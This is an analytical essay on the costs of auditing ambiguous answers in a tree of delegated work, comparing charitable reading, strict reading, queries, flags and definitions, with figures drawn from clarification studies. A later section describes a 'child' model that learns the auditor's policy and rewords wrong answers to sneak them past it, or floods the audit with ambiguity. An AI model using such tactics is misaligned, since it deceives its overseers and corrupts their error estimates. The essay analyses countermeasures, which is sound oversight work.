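- Definitions: writing them takes one minute a node and reading them half a minute, at all 1,000 nodes. They settle three quarters of the ambiguous nodes. The auditor reads the remaining 50 charitably, and 5 of those are wrong.

| Response | Missed errors | False alarms | Minutes spent on ambiguity | Total cost in minutes |
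|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read charitably | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Read strictly | 0 | 180 | 0 | 10,800 |
| Ask the child | 2 | 9 | 2,000 | 3,540 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Require definitions | 5 | 0 | 1,500 | 4,000 |

For example, asking takes 200 × 10 minutes for the queries, 2 × 500 for the missed errors and 9 × 60 for the false alarms. The two rules that add no time during the check take by far the most time overall. Their totals are close only by coincidence, because 20 missed errors at 500 minutes each take about as long as 180 false alarms at 60.

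The order in the table is also easy to change. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| A missed error costs less than 100 minutes | Read charitably |
| A missed error costs 100 to 347 minutes | Require definitions |
| A missed error costs more than 1,730 minutes | Flag |
| A false alarm costs less than 17.5 minutes | Read strictly |
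| A query costs more than 12.3 minutes | Require definitions |
| A flag costs less than 17.7 minutes | Flag |
| Only 10 of the 200 ambiguous answers are wrong | Require definitions |
| A model writes the definitions at no cost | Require definitions |

Each response ranks first under some assumptions, and some of the changes that alter the ranking are ordinary. A strict verdict takes little time if the child is a language model that can rewrite its answer in seconds and the auditor can recheck it quickly. A flag that records both verdicts on "Design A" takes a minute to settle, well under the 17.7 minutes in the table. If a query takes three minutes longer than assumed, definitions come out ahead.

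The audit favors definitions in one respect, because it checks every node that has them. If the 1,000 checked nodes were a sample from a tree of 10,000 nodes that all had definitions, the total would rise to 13,000 minutes. Definitions would then rank last, unless they prevented enough misunderstandings in the unchecked nodes to make up the difference.

An auditor that uses one response for all 200 nodes also ignores what it knows about each. Suppose it can sort them into 100 that look safe, of which 2 are wrong, and 100 that look doubtful, of which 18 are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, passing a node takes less time overall than asking about it. Passing the first group and asking about the second takes about 3,150 minutes, roughly 400 less than asking about all 200.

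### A verifier that decides whether to ask

The five-way comparison assumes that noticing an ambiguity takes no effort and always succeeds. The best recent figures on how well an AI model notices ambiguities come from operations research, which uses mathematical models to plan things such as production and deliveries. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that turn a manager's description of a problem into a mathematical model of this kind. If a production planner forgets to mention scheduled overtime, the system may recommend outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself.

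She and her colleagues had a language model rewrite published problems to include vague wording and deliberate errors. Of the 414 descriptions in the test, 323 lacked information that the system needed to correct them. A verifier, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, either accepted each description or sent it for clarification.

| | Verifier accepted | Verifier asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 57 | 34 | 91 |
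| Information missing | 37 | 286 | 323 |
| Total | 94 | 320 | 414 |

The verifier was right on 82.9% of the descriptions, and a policy of always asking would have been right on 78.0%. But accuracy counts a needless question and a wrong acceptance as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose that a clarification costs 1, that it always resolves the problem, and that a wrong acceptance costs L. The three policies then cost:

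- always accept = 323L
- always ask = 414
- use the verifier = 320 + 37L

The verifier is better than always accepting when 320 + 37L is less than 323L, which means L must be above about 1.12. It is better than always asking when 320 + 37L is less than 414, which means L must be below about 2.54. If a wrong acceptance does as much damage as three clarifications (L = 3), asking about every description is better than using the verifier.

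Clarification doesn't always work. In a separate test with a simulated user, it fully repaired 1,465 of 1,615 repairable descriptions (90.7%). If that rate holds here and each failed repair also adds L, the range rises slightly, to between 1.23 and 2.80. Clarifying descriptions with missing information also took an average of 1.81 replies from the user. The original range, which assumes that clarification always works, would be about 2.0 to 4.6 if measured in single replies.

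A wrong acceptance isn't always harmful either, since the system sometimes guesses the missing information correctly. Counting correct final solutions is therefore a more direct measure. She and colleagues report that 195 of the 414 solutions were right without clarification, 303 when the verifier decided when to ask, and 318 when every description that needed clarification got it. The verifier's 320 clarifications added 108 correct solutions, or about three clarifications per added solution. Clarifying the rest would take another 94 clarifications and add 15 correct solutions, or about six per added solution. By this measure, the verifier is the best of the three policies when avoiding a wrong solution is worth between 3.0 and 6.3 clarifications.

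That calculation relies on She and colleagues' assumption that a needless clarification leaves the solution unchanged. They pieced together results from separate runs and tested the verifier only once. Their simulated user replied by fixed rules, whereas real managers could be slower, vaguer or more annoyed. The language model that judged the repairs was also from the same family as the one that made them.

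For an audit, the share of ambiguous cases matters more than any of these details. In the study, 78% of the descriptions lacked information, so asking about everything wasted few questions. Suppose the same verifier, with the same error rates, read 1,000 nodes of which 200 were ambiguous. It would ask about 177 of the ambiguous nodes and 299 of the clear ones, and wrongly accept 23. It would then do better than always accepting if L is above 2.7, and better than always asking if L is below about 23. In the invented audit, one ambiguous answer in ten is wrong and a missed error is 50 times as bad as a query, so a wrong acceptance is on average about as bad as five queries, which is well inside that range.

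In a dialogue experiment in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), models had to work out which item in a shop a customer meant. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each question lost 0.1. About a third of the 2,483 test cases needed a question. Under this scoring, a policy that never asks and guesses at the unclear cases would average at most about 0.69 points. One that always asks at least one question, and then as many as it needs, would average about 0.88. Asking only when needed would average about 0.95. Asking too much is therefore much less harmful than asking too little when the gap between a right and a wrong answer is twenty times the deduction for a question.

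### A smaller sample with better verdicts

An auditor with a fixed amount of time can check fewer nodes if some of that time goes to queries. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 minutes, a node takes 5 minutes to check, and a query at an ambiguous node takes 10 more. Without queries, the auditor can check 200 nodes. If 20% of the nodes are ambiguous and the auditor queries each of those, the average time per node rises to 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 minutes, and the auditor can check about 142.

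The smaller sample gives a less precise error rate. With a true rate of 5%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.5 percentage points, for 200 nodes. For 142 nodes it is 1.8 points. But a reading rule may be biased, meaning that it gives a wrong rate on average however many nodes the auditor checks. Statisticians combine the two by adding the square of the bias to the square of the standard error. If queries remove the bias, asking gives the better estimate when:

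bias² > 0.05 × 0.95 × (1/142 − 1/200)

The right-hand side is about 0.000097, and its square root is just under 0.01, so asking is better if the rule it replaces has a bias of more than about 1 percentage point. With ten times as much time, the threshold falls to about 0.3 points, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

In the invented audit, suppose that 30 of the 800 clear nodes are also wrong, so the true error rate is 5%. The charitable auditor finds only those 30 and reports 3%, which is 2 points too low. The strict auditor also counts all 200 ambiguous nodes as errors and reports 23%, which is 18 points too high.

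Queries also bias the estimate. At the assumed rates, an auditor who uses them misses 2 errors and adds 9 false alarms, which gives an estimate of 5.7%. With this bias included, the typical total error is 2.1 points with queries and 2.3 with charitable reading, so an auditor who cared only about the error rate and had just 1,000 minutes would lose little by reading charitably.

If an auditor asked at only a random half of the ambiguous nodes and doubled the errors found there, the time saved would allow a sample of 167 nodes. But the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 2.0, because the estimate for the ambiguous nodes would depend on half as many queries per node checked. At these error rates, asking at only some of the ambiguous nodes becomes worthwhile when a query takes more than about 15 minutes.

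### When the child chooses its wording

A child whose goal is to get its answers past the auditor can work out how the auditor will respond and then choose its wording, so ambiguity may be deliberate. The analysis so far has assumed that ambiguity is accidental by treating p as a fixed property of the nodes.

Suppose the auditor in the example reads charitably, and the child learns this. The child can reword its 30 clear but wrong answers so that each has a reading that makes it right. The audit now has 230 ambiguous nodes, 50 of them wrong, so p among them has risen from 10% to about 22%. Reading charitably now takes 25,000 minutes instead of 10,000. Asking takes 5,340 if queries work as well as before, and strict reading still takes 10,800. Charitable reading has become the slowest option, although the minutes counted for each query and each error are the same as before.

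Recalculating p doesn't solve this. If the auditor starts sending queries, vague wording no longer helps the child, which may stop using it. Wrong answers then become rare among the ambiguous nodes, p drops below 2.9%, and by the table, the auditor should pass those nodes without a query. Once the auditor does that, vague wording helps the child again. Because the queries caused the low p, it isn't a reason to stop sending them.

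The auditor can break the cycle by committing in advance to ask at a random share of the ambiguous nodes, whatever their p. Suppose a child gains 1 point when an answer passes, loses D points when the auditor catches a wrong one, and gets nothing for admitting that it doesn't know. If the auditor asks at a share a of the ambiguous nodes and a query exposes 90% of the wrong answers, a vague wrong answer earns on average:

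1 − 0.9 × a × (1 + D)

Admitting ignorance is better for the child when a is above 1/(0.9 × (1 + D)). The auditor has to ask at 56% of the ambiguous nodes when D = 1, but at only 11% when D = 9. A heavy penalty lets the auditor ask less often, but an honest child loses more if it is penalized for a right answer.

The 90% isn't fixed either, because a strategic child will try to give replies that pass. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built can treat an answer as honest evidence of what the user meant only because the user and the assistant want the same outcome. A child that wants to pass breaks this assumption, though questioning a snapshot limits the damage.

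A child can also use ambiguity to waste the auditor's time. If it makes 60% of its answers ambiguous instead of 20%, the average node takes 11 minutes, and the auditor can check only 90 nodes in 1,000 minutes. Most of the child's wrong answers will never be in the sample, so it doesn't need to get any particular one past a query. Counting each child's ambiguous nodes exposes this tactic, and penalizing the child for the ones whose wording it introduced discourages it.

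### An order of steps

An auditor who wants to use all of this could work as follows:

1. Before drawing any nodes, write down the four prices, fix default meanings for the common terms, and choose the share of ambiguous nodes that will get a query at random.
2. Draw a node and read it together with its parent.
3. List the admissible readings and the verdict on each. If the verdicts agree, record the verdict and move on.
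4. Look for text that settles the meaning, starting with how the parent uses the answer. If something does, rate the node on that reading.
5. If nothing does, estimate p. Pass or fail the node if p falls outside the range where queries and flags are worth their price, unless the node is in the random share.
6. Otherwise, question a snapshot of the child and apply the reply to every node that uses the term in the same way.
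7. If the replies conflict, or if only somebody higher in the tree could know the answer, flag the node with the verdict on each reading.
8. Report open flags as a range in the error rate.

The third and fourth steps come early because they take little effort and often make the rest unnecessary. The later steps depend on how much effort each option takes, and a different order is better in some circumstances.

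| Circumstance | Change to the steps |
|---|---|
| The parent would notice and fix a wrong answer in minutes | Pass more nodes at step 5 |
| Nobody could undo the effects of a wrong answer | Flag at a much lower p, and keep queries for the least doubtful nodes |
| The child may be trying to mislead | Raise the random share, and never question a live child |
| The developers have kept no snapshot | Go from step 5 straight to a flag |
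| The auditor checks most nodes, or many nodes share a few terms | Require definitions before step 2 |
| The child can easily be precise, and a rewrite costs almost nothing | Read strictly at step 5 and send the answer back |

A rule that rejects a whole tree for one failed node also changes the thresholds, because a false alarm then means rebuilding a sound tree. Suppose rebuilding takes 2,000 minutes and the other figures stay the same. A query that wrongly fails 5% of right answers then adds up to 100 minutes of expected rebuilding, which is more time than a flag takes. The auditor should pass a node when the chance that its answer is wrong is below 6%, flag it between 6% and 98.5%, and fail it without a second opinion only above 98.5%.
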